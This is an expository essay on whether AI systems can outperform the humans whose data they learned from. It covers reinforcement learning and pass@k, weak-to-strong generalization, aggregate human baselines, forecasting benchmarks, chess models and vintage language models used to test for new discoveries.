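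Silver and Sutton write that a system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. Like Farrell, they argue that people moved beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world, which a pure imitator can't do.

In mathematics, supporters of this view cite DeepMind's AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Nearly all of its data came from its own attempts, but this doesn't show how much the human proofs contributed. Without them, it might have found too few proofs to learn from.

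Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the game-playing systems never progressed from simulators with clear rewards to open-ended problems. A game of Go has a definite winner, but a medical treatment may take years to show its effects, and people may disagree about what counts as success. They suggest a reward that combines many measurements, such as heart rate, sleep and steps walked, and adapts to what the user wants. They only sketch this idea, and it would again depend partly on people's judgement.

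### Why a model can't learn from problems it never solves

A language model can't start from nothing as AlphaGo Zero did, because random text would practically never contain a correct proof. Developers start from a base model, one that has learned to predict text, and have it attempt problems with answers that a computer can check. In a common method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem. Attempt *i* earns a reward *rᵢ* of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training then raises or lowers its probability in proportion to

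$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets a score of +1.73 and each failure a score of −0.58, so the model moves towards whatever it did in the two successful attempts.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every score is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will include a success. AlphaGo Zero didn't face this difficulty, because when a program plays against itself, one side wins every game.

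### The dispute over pass@k

If a model can learn only from successes it already has, reinforcement learning may just make those successes more frequent. Researchers call this sharpening. To test for it, they use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Researchers average this over all the problems in a test. Here is an invented example with two problems, A and B:

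| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 42% | 93% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

Training makes the model more than seven times as likely to succeed on a single attempt. With 100 attempts, the base model does better, because it nearly always solves A and usually solves B, while the trained model can no longer solve B.

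*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in real models, which were compared before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had only a few attempts, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

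With hundreds of attempts, a model may reach a right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' solutions to the hardest grade-school mathematics problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of the 25 it had solved. The pattern also appeared in programming, where lucky guesses are very unlikely because a program has to pass a series of tests.

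They also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model. They checked only two problems, and on those the solutions were about as probable as the base model's own more typical answers, which suggests that training had not introduced solutions the base model was unlikely to produce. By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

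Mathematics and programming are common in pretraining data, so sharpening might be less typical of tasks that a base model has rarely seen. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing 14 base models with their finished versions on tasks that require using software tools over several steps. On a simulated shopping site, the finished version of Gemma 4 31B solved 26% of tasks on all 128 attempts, while the base model solved none that reliably. But the finished version never solved 44% of the tasks, compared with 12.4% for the base model.

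Oh and colleagues also calculated how much each model gained from extra attempts. In 36 of 42 comparisons, the finished model gained less than the base model. A smaller gain doesn't always mean that the finished model solved fewer tasks in the end, because a model that succeeds sooner also gains less from retrying. The developers haven't fully disclosed how they trained the finished models, so we can't attribute the losses to reinforcement learning alone.

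### Studies that found new successes

Other researchers have found that reinforcement learning can expand what a model can do. For *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The training method penalises a model for drifting too far from a reference copy, so the researchers periodically updated that copy to let the model keep changing. The trained model solved some tasks that the original had failed on every attempt.

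The longer training may explain why ProRL's results differ from those of studies that used shorter, standard methods. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on experience with this kind of training, describes a base model that solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts, while the trained version solved 19. The team cancelled a longer run because of this result, but it had not tried ProRL's method, so the result doesn't contradict ProRL's.

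In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) suggest that training on worked solutions, not the rewards in reinforcement learning, narrows what a model explores. They trained a billion-parameter model from scratch and saved copies along the way. They applied reinforcement learning directly to some copies and trained others on worked solutions first, as developers usually do. On grade-school mathematics, direct reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while reinforcement learning after worked solutions raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32.

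This can't be the full explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in their mathematics experiments and still found sharpening. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, but some base models in the earlier study needed hundreds to catch up. Bansal and colleagues also used a much smaller model, which had seen far less text and so had more left to learn.

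To give a model correct solutions where it had none, Cai and colleagues found problems it rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, trained it on a stronger model's solutions to a few of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Over three rounds and five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had left unsolved, counting each model separately.

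That figure probably overstates the improvement. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of missing it in 256 attempts and a 40% chance of solving it in the next 256, so the base models might have solved some of the 226 with another 256 attempts. If the trained models had kept all their earlier successes, 312 problems would have remained unsolved. They left 350 unsolved, so they must have lost 38. The main comparison also didn't include models trained only on the stronger model's solutions, so some of the gain may have come from imitating that model.

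### What would decide between sharpening and new ability

No number of failures can prove that a base model is unable to solve a problem. If it fails all 256 attempts, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 1.2%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. For long solutions, the distinction between sharpening an existing ability and creating a new one can also lose its practical meaning. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will find the whole solution, on average, once in ten billion attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model will solve the problem 35% of the time. This could be called sharpening, since the base model already had some chance of producing the solution, but nobody could have obtained it from that model in practice.

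We therefore need to fix the number of attempts in advance, and preferably control which skills a model has before reinforcement learning begins. Qu (2026) did both in *Primitives and Paths*, building on an earlier experiment by Yuan and colleagues. In that experiment, models learned two functions, *f* and *g*, and then learned through reinforcement learning to combine them as *f*(*g*(*x*)), a composition they had not seen before.

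Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any tens. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. The models carried out each operation almost perfectly but solved none of 150 new problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each. All three then received the same reinforcement learning. Two still solved none, while Gemma-3-1B succeeded on 48% of single attempts.

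According to the training records, Gemma had solved only 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, and those rare successes were apparently enough for it to learn from. It had failed 9,600 times in a row on the new problems, so by any ordinary standard it gained a new ability. But someone who allowed the base model 100,000 attempts might call the same change sharpening.

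Combining known operations is easier than inventing a method. For *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught models arithmetic in a scrambled number system. Some problems involved finding the result of a series of operations, and others involved finding the starting number from the result. Working forwards through the operations suited one kind of problem, and working backwards from the result suited the other. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, models that had seen both methods were right at least 95% of the time. Models that had seen only one method did not invent the other, and their accuracy levelled off at about 60% if they had seen the forward method and about 50% if they had seen the backward one.

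Other tests gave similar results. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. They found that reinforcement learning helped models solve larger puzzles and build expressions with structures they had not seen in training. But *OMEGA* (2025) reports that accuracy stayed near zero in most cases on mathematics problems that required a new strategy. So reinforcement learning can teach small language models to combine and extend the methods they have, but it rarely gives them a method they never try. These experiments were much smaller than the training of a leading commercial model, and a larger model that tries more approaches will have more successes to learn from.

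*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that a higher pass@k doesn't prove a model has found new reasoning strategies, since the model may have made an old strategy more reliable. Stronger evidence would be a method that was demonstrably absent from the training data, that the base model didn't produce within a budget set in advance, and that the trained model then used on new kinds of problems.

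Yue and colleagues may be right about sharpening, but that wouldn't show that aggregation explains the gain. They compared trained models with base models, not with people, and a base model may already produce solutions that nobody has written. Sharpening by reward also differs from lowering the temperature, which reinforces a common mistake. A reward for correct answers can correct that mistake, as long as the model sometimes avoids it.

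### More computation without more learning

A system can also improve its score without learning anything. If a computer can check the answers, a program can run the same model many times and return the first answer that passes, so the model's pass@k becomes its score. Oh and colleagues tested how well eight base models used software tools, without changing the models' parameters. On average, the models solved 5.6% of tasks on the first attempt. With a harness, a simple prompt and a more forgiving way of reading the models' commands, this rose to 15.6%. Within 32 attempts, the models solved 49.1%.

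Generating many answers and keeping the ones a checker accepts works only if the checker is reliable. Suppose a model is right once in 100 attempts, and a checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Only about 17% of the accepted answers will be right, however long the search runs. Without a checker, a program can take a vote among the model's answers, but this helps only if the right answer is the most common one.

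A game-playing program searches by considering possible moves, its opponent's replies and its own next moves, then picking the move that leads to the best positions. Silver and colleagues measured how much search mattered to AlphaGo Zero by having its network choose moves without it. Its rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the first version of AlphaGo.

Search contributed even more than this, because AlphaGo Zero's network was trained to predict the moves that its own search had chosen. The network therefore benefited from earlier searches even when it played without search. In a sense it was also an imitator, but it imitated a player stronger than itself that improved whenever the network did.

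### When the model knew more than its teachers

A model may also outperform the people who labelled its training examples because it learned from other people first. OpenAI researchers studied this with a weak model in place of the human labellers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues trained a strong model, GPT-4, on labels from a model about as capable as the much weaker GPT-2. They measured how much of the gap between the two it closed:

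$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{score with correct labels} - \text{weak teacher's score}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the same student would have scored 90% with correct labels, the student has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap, although the labels it was trained on contained all of the teacher's mistakes.

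The student can beat its teacher partly because it doesn't reproduce every random error, as in Goldberg's experiment with clinicians. But GPT-4 also had knowledge from its pretraining, so the weak labels may have served mainly to identify the task. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization*. They asked a small model to answer questions in the style of a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the model named John Wayne in fluent pirate language. They then showed GPT-3.5 other pirate answers from the small model and asked the same question. GPT-3.5 also answered as a pirate but correctly named Paul Newman, using the style of the small model's answers and a fact it had already learned.

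Somerstep and colleagues also proved a limit on ordinary training with weak labels. In their mathematical model, a student that follows the labels closely copies the teacher's errors, while a student that stays close to its earlier behaviour doesn't fully learn the task. A student between these extremes can still beat the teacher, so the theorem doesn't contradict the result with GPT-4. They propose having the strong model rewrite the weak answers, as GPT-3.5 did with the pirate's, and then training it on the corrected versions.

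The same thing can happen with human labels. If a model trained on nurses' diagnoses outperforms the nurses, the reason may be that it also learned from medical textbooks during pretraining. It may not outperform everyone whose writing it learned from, since that includes the textbooks' authors.

Sometimes the extra knowledge comes from computer code. For *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) trained robots on tasks that people operating them by remote control completed in at most one of ten attempts, such as carrying a plate of round tomatoes without spilling any. They had an AI coding agent write rules that corrected dangerous commands, for example by limiting how far the plate could tilt, and revise the rules after each round of failures. With these rules, operators succeeded 70% to 90% of the time. Robots trained on the resulting data, with the same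 rules still running, succeeded 60% to 70% of the time. The robots did better than the unaided operators, but they had learned from commands that the rules had already corrected.

### Attributing a gain by removal

To find out where a gain came from, we can remove each possible source and measure what remains:

1. Choose the tasks, the answer key and the people to compare the system with, and record the full system's score.
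2. Remove search. Allow one attempt, with no tools, no looking ahead and no written reasoning.
3. Remove outcome feedback by testing the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Give it a suitable prompt or harness, so that it doesn't fail merely because it answers in the wrong format.
4. Remove other data by retraining the model without stronger models' solutions, direct measurements or texts by people outside the comparison.
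5. Compare the score that remains with the scores of the people it learned from. Imitation can account only for whatever lead is left.

The order matters, because the sources can overlap. Suppose a model scores 20% with neither search nor outcome feedback:

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Without outcome feedback | 20% | 50% |
| With outcome feedback | 45% | 60% |

Removing search from the full system lowers its score by 15 points, and removing feedback lowers it by 10. These drops add up to only 25 points, although the full system scores 40 points more than the model with neither, because search and feedback can each partly make up for the other's absence. We should therefore test every combination. If we want a single figure for each source, we can average what it adds when introduced first and second. Search adds 30 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second,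 for an average of 22.5. Feedback adds 25 or 10, for an average of 17.5. The averages add up to the full 40 points.

Sources of improvement can also reinforce each other. Bansal and colleagues found that adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining made later reinforcement learning much more effective on competition problems, while quadrupling the size of the model did not. Part of that gain would disappear if we removed either the text or the rewards.

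Their experiment is a good model for this procedure because they applied different training methods to copies of the same network and knew exactly what text it had been trained on. Outsiders can limit a commercial model's search to some extent, but they usually can't test the version from before reinforcement learning, and they can't retrain the model with selected data removed. Only the developers can carry out the full procedure on the systems that most clearly outperform people.

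## Comparing a system with the best combination of human answers

Outsiders can run one test without access to a system's training. They collect many people's answers to the same questions, combine them as well as they can, and compare the combined answers' score with the system's. If aggregation explains why the system outperforms individuals, the system shouldn't outperform the best combination of their answers, but a system that has learned the rules behind the answers could.

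### Building the aggregate baseline

The aggregate baseline is the best score that a fixed rule can reach by combining the population's answers to the same questions. The simplest rule is a plain vote or, for numbers, a mean or median. This counts everyone equally, so weaker members can make the combined answer less accurate than the best member's. Suppose five people answer yes-or-no questions independently. One is right 90% of the time and the other four are each right 70% of the time. A majority vote is right 89.0% of the time, slightly less often than the best person alone.

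An accuracy-weighted vote does better. If people's mistakes are independent, the best weight for someone who is right with probability *p* is

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The best person gets a weight of 2.20 and each of the others gets 0.85, so the other four can outvote the best person only if they all agree. This weighted vote is right 91.7% of the time. A system that scored 91% would beat the best person and the plain vote but still fall short of the best combination of these five people's answers.

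Real mistakes are rarely independent, so a third method is to fit a rule for combining people's answers, using questions whose correct answers are known. Such a rule can give less weight to people who copy one another, or add 6 to every estimate if the group is usually 6 too low. Researchers have to fit it on one set of questions and score it on another, because a rule with many adjustable weights can match the first set by luck. The rule should also take only people's answers as input, not the questions, because otherwise it could learn to answer the questions itself.

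The people also need the same information as the system. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares language models with a prediction market, where people bet on future events and the price of a bet serves as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability. The closing price reflects news from long after a model's training data ends, so the paper also uses the last price before the training data ends.

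A small panel can make the baseline too low. If people's errors have a correlation of 0.1, the average of ten people's estimates has almost twice the error variance of the average of an unlimited crowd (0.19σ² compared with 0.1σ²). A system could therefore beat the panel without beating the population the panel came from.

### Why beating the best person on each question is not enough

Cunningham's super-strong grade compares a system with whoever comes closest on each question, but a simple average of people's answers can sometimes meet that standard. For example, if the true value is 100 and two people estimate 90 and 110, each is off by 10, but their average is exactly right.

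If the truth were 120, the mean would be off by 20 and the closer person by only 10. A large crowd can also make the grade too hard for reasons unrelated to skill. If 1,000 people answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, somebody is practically always right, so the best answer to each question scores 100% although nobody knows anything. Picking out those answers requires knowing the correct answers already. The aggregate baseline is a better standard because its rule has to work without the correct answers.

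### What aggregation predicts

The aggregation view makes four predictions that researchers can check:

| Prediction | How to check it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising gains disappear at a temperature of 1 | Run the same model at temperatures near 0 and at 1 | The model keeps its lead at 1 |
| The gain shrinks as the population becomes more skilled or more alike | Train identical models on different groups | The lead stays the same or grows |
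| The gain fails where people share errors | Find questions on which most people chose the same wrong answer | The model is often right on these questions |
| The gain stops at the aggregate baseline | Compare the model with the best rule fitted on other questions | The model clearly beats every such rule |

The ChessFormer results fit the first two predictions, but other views can also explain them. Sampling at a temperature of 1 adds random slips to any model's play, even if the model has learned general rules. A more skilled population also leaves less room for improvement on any test with a maximum score. The first prediction applies only to denoising, because selection can work at a temperature of 1.

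The third prediction needs care when the specialists who know the right answer are a minority. A model that follows them will contradict the majority, so we should compare it with a rule that gives specialists more weight. The fourth prediction separates the views most clearly but is the hardest to test, because it requires many people's answers to the same questions the model is asked.

### Forecasters, crowds and markets

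Forecasting supplies such answers, and events later show who was right. Researchers often measure accuracy by the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. These comparisons don't fit the definition of the baseline exactly, because the AI systems learned from far more people than the forecasters they are compared with, and many also search the news.

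*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test made up only of questions about the future. Expert forecasters beat the best language model of the time on a set of 200 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later reported that superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records, still led the best models by 0.017 Brier points. That gap equals about a year of progress for the models. By July 2026, the institute could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The top system, from the company Cassi AI, gathers recent news and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first system to rank above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

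The human score here is based on the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, so it is already an aggregate. A reader of an earlier Forecasting Research Institute post objected that comparing one model with a crowd's median is unfair, because the median is usually more accurate than any particular member. But a test of aggregation should compare the model with a combined forecast, and a fitted rule for combining the forecasts might be a stronger baseline than the median.

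The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and the AI systems answered later questions. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty but warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving systems with a fixed human score. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, but the criticism is fair, and the institute has planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

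ForecastBench also supplies a recent market price with each market question, so a system can start from a combination of human forecasts. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how much this helps. On the scale used, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
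| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the supplied price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The test models would have done better by copying the market price. Dominus also tested 527 entries against the market and found that 442 did significantly worse and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus says it compared entries with the price forecasters saw, but it used the price from the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and more accurate. Some of the 442 may therefore have been as accurate as the price forecasters saw.

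Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the market, and each would have passed if it had been the only entry tested. Dominus considers this fair evidence because other people had singled both out beforehand. That reasoning holds for the superforecasters, who were the reference group from the start, but it is less convincing for Cassi's system, because the institute singled it out for a high score on the same leaderboard.

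The superforecasters' result also shows that a market price isn't necessarily the best combination of human forecasts. On the 57 market questions from their round settled by August 2026, their median had a better Brier score than the market (0.083 against 0.100). A system could therefore beat the market and still only match a better combination of human forecasts.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a cleaner comparison. AI systems, or bots, and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions at about the same time, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus takes the median forecast of each team on yes-or-no questions and scores the bots by

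$$100 \times \ln\frac{\text{probability the bots gave to what happened}}{\text{probability the professionals gave to it}}$$

It chooses the bot team by ranking the bots on separate questions, so luck on the shared questions can't affect which bots are selected. In the second quarter of 2025, the ten best bots averaged −20.03, meaning they typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. The score was −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Neither 2026 score differs significantly from zero.

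Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring. But the professionals could read and discuss one another's forecasts, so even their individual scores reflect some pooling.

The bots' results also show how much the rule for combining answers matters. In summer, the median of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the −0.26 of the ten best. A human baseline that counted every participant equally could be just as misleading, because a system might beat it without coming close to the best combination of human answers.

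Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. On 20 August 2026, with the summer cup still under way, they held five of the top ten places, including first. But *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares recent tournament results to exhibition matches, even though de Neufville works with a company that builds one of the bots.

AI systems have reached the level of strong human aggregates, but none has clearly passed it. That fits the fourth prediction, but it would also fit a system that was improving quickly and happened to be level with people in 2026. If human aggregates set the limit, the bots' score against the professionals should level off near zero. Otherwise, it should become clearly positive. Even levelling off would be ambiguous, because no forecaster, human or AI, can predict some events any better.

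Another test is whether the system makes the same errors as people. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous math problems, by the end of the year, and AI then solved one. A single unlikely event is weak evidence of bias, but we would expect repeated misses in the same direction if the systems had learned a bias that people share. The systems may instead have made the same mistake independently, by extrapolating too cautiously from the same history.

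On more ordinary questions, the errors overlap less. *TimeSeek* (2026) found correlations of only 0.19 to 0.41 between the size of language models' errors and the size of the market's. The models were most competitive where the market was least certain. This suggests they weren't simply reproducing the market's view, though a poor forecaster's errors would also differ from the market's.

### A chess vote that nobody has held

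The obvious test in chess is to compare a model trained on players of one strength with a vote by such players. The best candidates for this test are the Maia models, nine networks that each learned to predict the moves of Lichess players at one rating level, from 1100 to 1900. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* reports that each plays above the level it was trained on, and likens the weakest to "a committee of 1100-rated players" whose individual mistakes average out.

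If every Maia model gains something, including the one trained on players rated 1900, that counts slightly against the second prediction, because the ChessFormer trained on players rated up to 1500 gained nothing. However, the Maia models have a different design, and the prediction is only that the gain shrinks, not that it disappears at 1500. A proper check would measure all nine gains against the same opponents.

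*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports that each Maia chess model was usually best at predicting the moves of players one rating band above those it had learned from. This is an indirect clue that a vote among 1100-rated players resembles the choices of slightly stronger ones, but stronger players might also be easier to predict because they blunder less erratically.

Nobody seems to have compared a Maia with a real committee. Old games can't supply the votes, because most positions in them occur only once. Researchers would have to show the same new positions to many players. *DeliChess* (2026), a study of group discussion, did something close to this. Participants each chose among five candidate moves in a chess puzzle, discussed the puzzle in a group and then chose again. Researchers could count the choices made before the discussion as votes.

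To test Maia, researchers could ask 50 players rated about 1100 to choose a move in each of several hundred new positions, without giving them a list of candidates. They could then use Stockfish to evaluate the most popular move in each position and the move chosen by the Maia trained on such players. Denoising would be enough to explain Maia's extra strength if the two were about equally good, but not if Maia's moves were clearly better.

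### Labels that annotators disagree about

In tests based on human labels, the answer key may itself be a record of people's habits. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared people with 13 embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers to compare their meanings. Across 26 combinations of task and language, people averaged 77.6 and the best model averaged 80.1. In 14 of the 26, the models fell outside the statistical range for human performance, often where the annotators disagreed.

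| Task | Agreement between annotators | Human score | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the emotion in an English message | 0.39 | 45.8 | 87.1 |
| Grouping scientific papers by field | −0.001 | 49.2 | 84.6 |
| Ranking English texts by relevance | 0.64 to 0.85 | 87.2 | 96.4 |
| Judging sentiment in Arabic | Only one annotator | 95.0 | 77.5 |

The agreement measures differ, but on each, 1 means perfect agreement and values near 0 mean almost none. The best model's emotion score may be wrong, because the paper also lists 87.1 as that model's average over four English classification tasks.

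In one of the emotion examples, the writer feels like "a noob" when customers make dull jokes that the writer is supposed to find funny. The writer could be sad, angry or surprised. El Assadi and colleagues conclude that a model that scores high on such messages has probably learned which label the dataset's makers tended to choose, and doesn't understand emotions better than people do. Similarly, a paper about learning from sound and video could be grouped with research on audio, computer vision or machine learning, so a model can match the official grouping only by learning its conventions.

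The explanation doesn't account for every result. Annotators agreed well when ranking texts by relevance, but the best model beat them by nine points. On Arabic sentiment, the human annotator beat every model by a wide margin.

Denoising also predicts the largest gains where individual labels are noisiest, and HUME can't distinguish it from learned conventions because most tasks had only one or two annotators, too few for a vote. Each annotator judged only 20 to 50 items. Suppose annotators match the official emotion 46% of the time and spread their other choices evenly over the remaining five emotions, at about 11% each. A large crowd's vote would then match the official label almost every time, and a model that scored 87% would be below the aggregate baseline. If the annotators instead share a preference for some other label, the vote would do badly and the same model would score far above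 it.

### What passing or failing would prove

A system that beats a well-built aggregate of a panel's answers has done something other than combine those answers by the rules tested. It may have generalised, but it may also have used search, outcome feedback or newer information. Or its training data may have included writing by people better informed than the panel, as when a model beats a vote among nurses because it was trained on medical textbooks. For commercial language models, we can't rule this out by choosing a better panel, because nobody can assemble everyone who wrote the training data.

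Failing proves less than it seems to. A chess network may keep track of the board and follow the rules in positions nobody has seen, yet still choose worse moves than a committee. A system can even be less accurate than the crowd and know something the crowd doesn't. If the crowd's errors have a typical size of σ_c, the system's have a typical size of σ_s, neither is biased, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, giving the system some weight improves on the crowd whenever

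$$\rho < \frac{\sigma_c}{\sigma_s}$$

Suppose the crowd is typically off by 10, the system is typically off by 12.5, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. The best weighted average of the two gives the system about a third of the weight and is typically off by 8.9. The improvement would show that the system adds information to this crowd's answers, though another person might too.

The baseline also needs answers to combine. For a new chess position or a question about next year's inflation, researchers can collect some. For a mathematical problem that nobody has solved, there are no solutions to combine. Mathematicians could vote on whether a conjecture is true, but the vote wouldn't give them a proof. If we gave the baseline a score of zero for having no answer, any correct solution would beat it, including one that a model had pieced together from published results.

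We could combine people's answers to similar problems instead, but we would need a way to decide which problems are similar and how to adapt the answers, and that may require the ability we are testing for. For unsolved problems, we therefore have to ask whether the training data already contained the solution or the method behind it.

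## Testing for discoveries that the training data could not contain

Outsiders usually can't check what a commercial model's training data contained. In *The Refutability Gap*, Mossel argues that reports of language models deriving new science therefore don't yet count as rigorous scientific claims. A critic who can't search the training data can't show that it already contained the supposedly new idea.

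Researchers can test a model on a discovery made after its training data ends, or in an invented world whose rules nobody has written about.

### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 could discover general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. The theory explains gravity as the curving of space and time by matter and energy. Nobody had this theory in 1911, so no vote among physicists could have produced it.

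The most detailed version of this idea, the Einstein test, applies to any major breakthrough:

1. The developers submit their system's design and training procedure.
2. Experts choose a breakthrough that the developers don't know about in advance, and collect what people knew before it. The system can train on this collection and consult it during the test.
3. The testers describe the problems that scientists of the time faced, without pointing to the clues that later proved important.
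4. The system can request experiments. The experts supply the results if scientists of the time could have obtained them.
5. The system passes if its answer is equivalent to the historical breakthrough or better.

To test imitation training alone, we would have to leave out the fourth step, because a system that learns from its own experiments is no longer only imitating.

Passing this test would be strong evidence that a system can go beyond its data, but failing it would show very little, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to discover general relativity. A fairer test might start with discoveries that several people made independently, such as natural selection, which Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both found, and work up to those that only one person made.

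The cutoff date also determines what the test measures. In 1907, Einstein realised that someone in a sealed room can't tell the pull of gravity from steady acceleration. This idea, the equivalence principle, led to general relativity, and he had published it by 1911. A model with a 1911 cutoff could therefore have read it, and would only have to find the rest of the theory. To test whether a model could come up with the principle itself, we would need a cutoff of 1906.

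### Models trained on old text

The simplest approach is to tell a modern model to ignore what it learned about later events. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) describes prompts that tell a model its memory ends on 31 December of a chosen year. But *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) warns that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bears on a question only indirectly. For example, a model told that it is 1928 might never mention the crash of 1929 but still advise against buying shares.

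*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) proposes judging a model's research questions by what scientists went on to do, and it has the same difficulty. Its procedure fully controls which documents the model can look up, but does not remove later knowledge stored in the model's parameters. The paper treats that knowledge as a threat to declare and audit.

A vintage model, a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date, avoids most of this problem. Three of these models have cutoffs that suit different discoveries:

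| Model | Parameters | Latest training text | A later discovery to test it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | Light quanta (1905) |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | General relativity (1915) |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | Turing's theory of computing machines (1936) |

GPT-1900, from a project called Machina Mirabilis, has come closest to taking the Einstein test. It produced isolated hints that light comes in separate packets of energy, or quanta, but generally failed to reach the physics developed after its training cutoff.

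In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained talkie on 260 billion tokens of English text, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They then tested whether vintage models, whose training text was written before digital computers existed, could learn to program. They gave the models a few randomly chosen Python functions and allowed 100 attempts at each new problem.

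The vintage models did far worse than models of the same design trained on web text, which includes code, but they improved slowly with size. Their correct programs were all either single lines, such as one that adds two numbers, or small changes to an example. In one problem, a function encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write a function to decode it. Talkie did this by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

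Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. Talkie could have learned from its old books that subtraction undoes addition, and it seems to have applied that knowledge in a language it had only just seen. That would be modest generalisation. But a model with 100 attempts can also change a sign by luck. Testing a program that makes random small edits to the examples would show how often luck produces a correct answer.

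TypewriterLM has the best cutoff for general relativity. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained it on 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913. They mainly measured the model's knowledge and how much of it, if any, came from after the cutoff, and they consider models without such leaks crucial for an Einstein test. A model could hardly be expected to arrive at general relativity without training on the physics of 1913, and this collection may contain little of it. The texts are in English, but Einstein published his early papers in German. Almost 98% of the collection comes from a single set of library books, and only 0.13% from a set of scientific papers.

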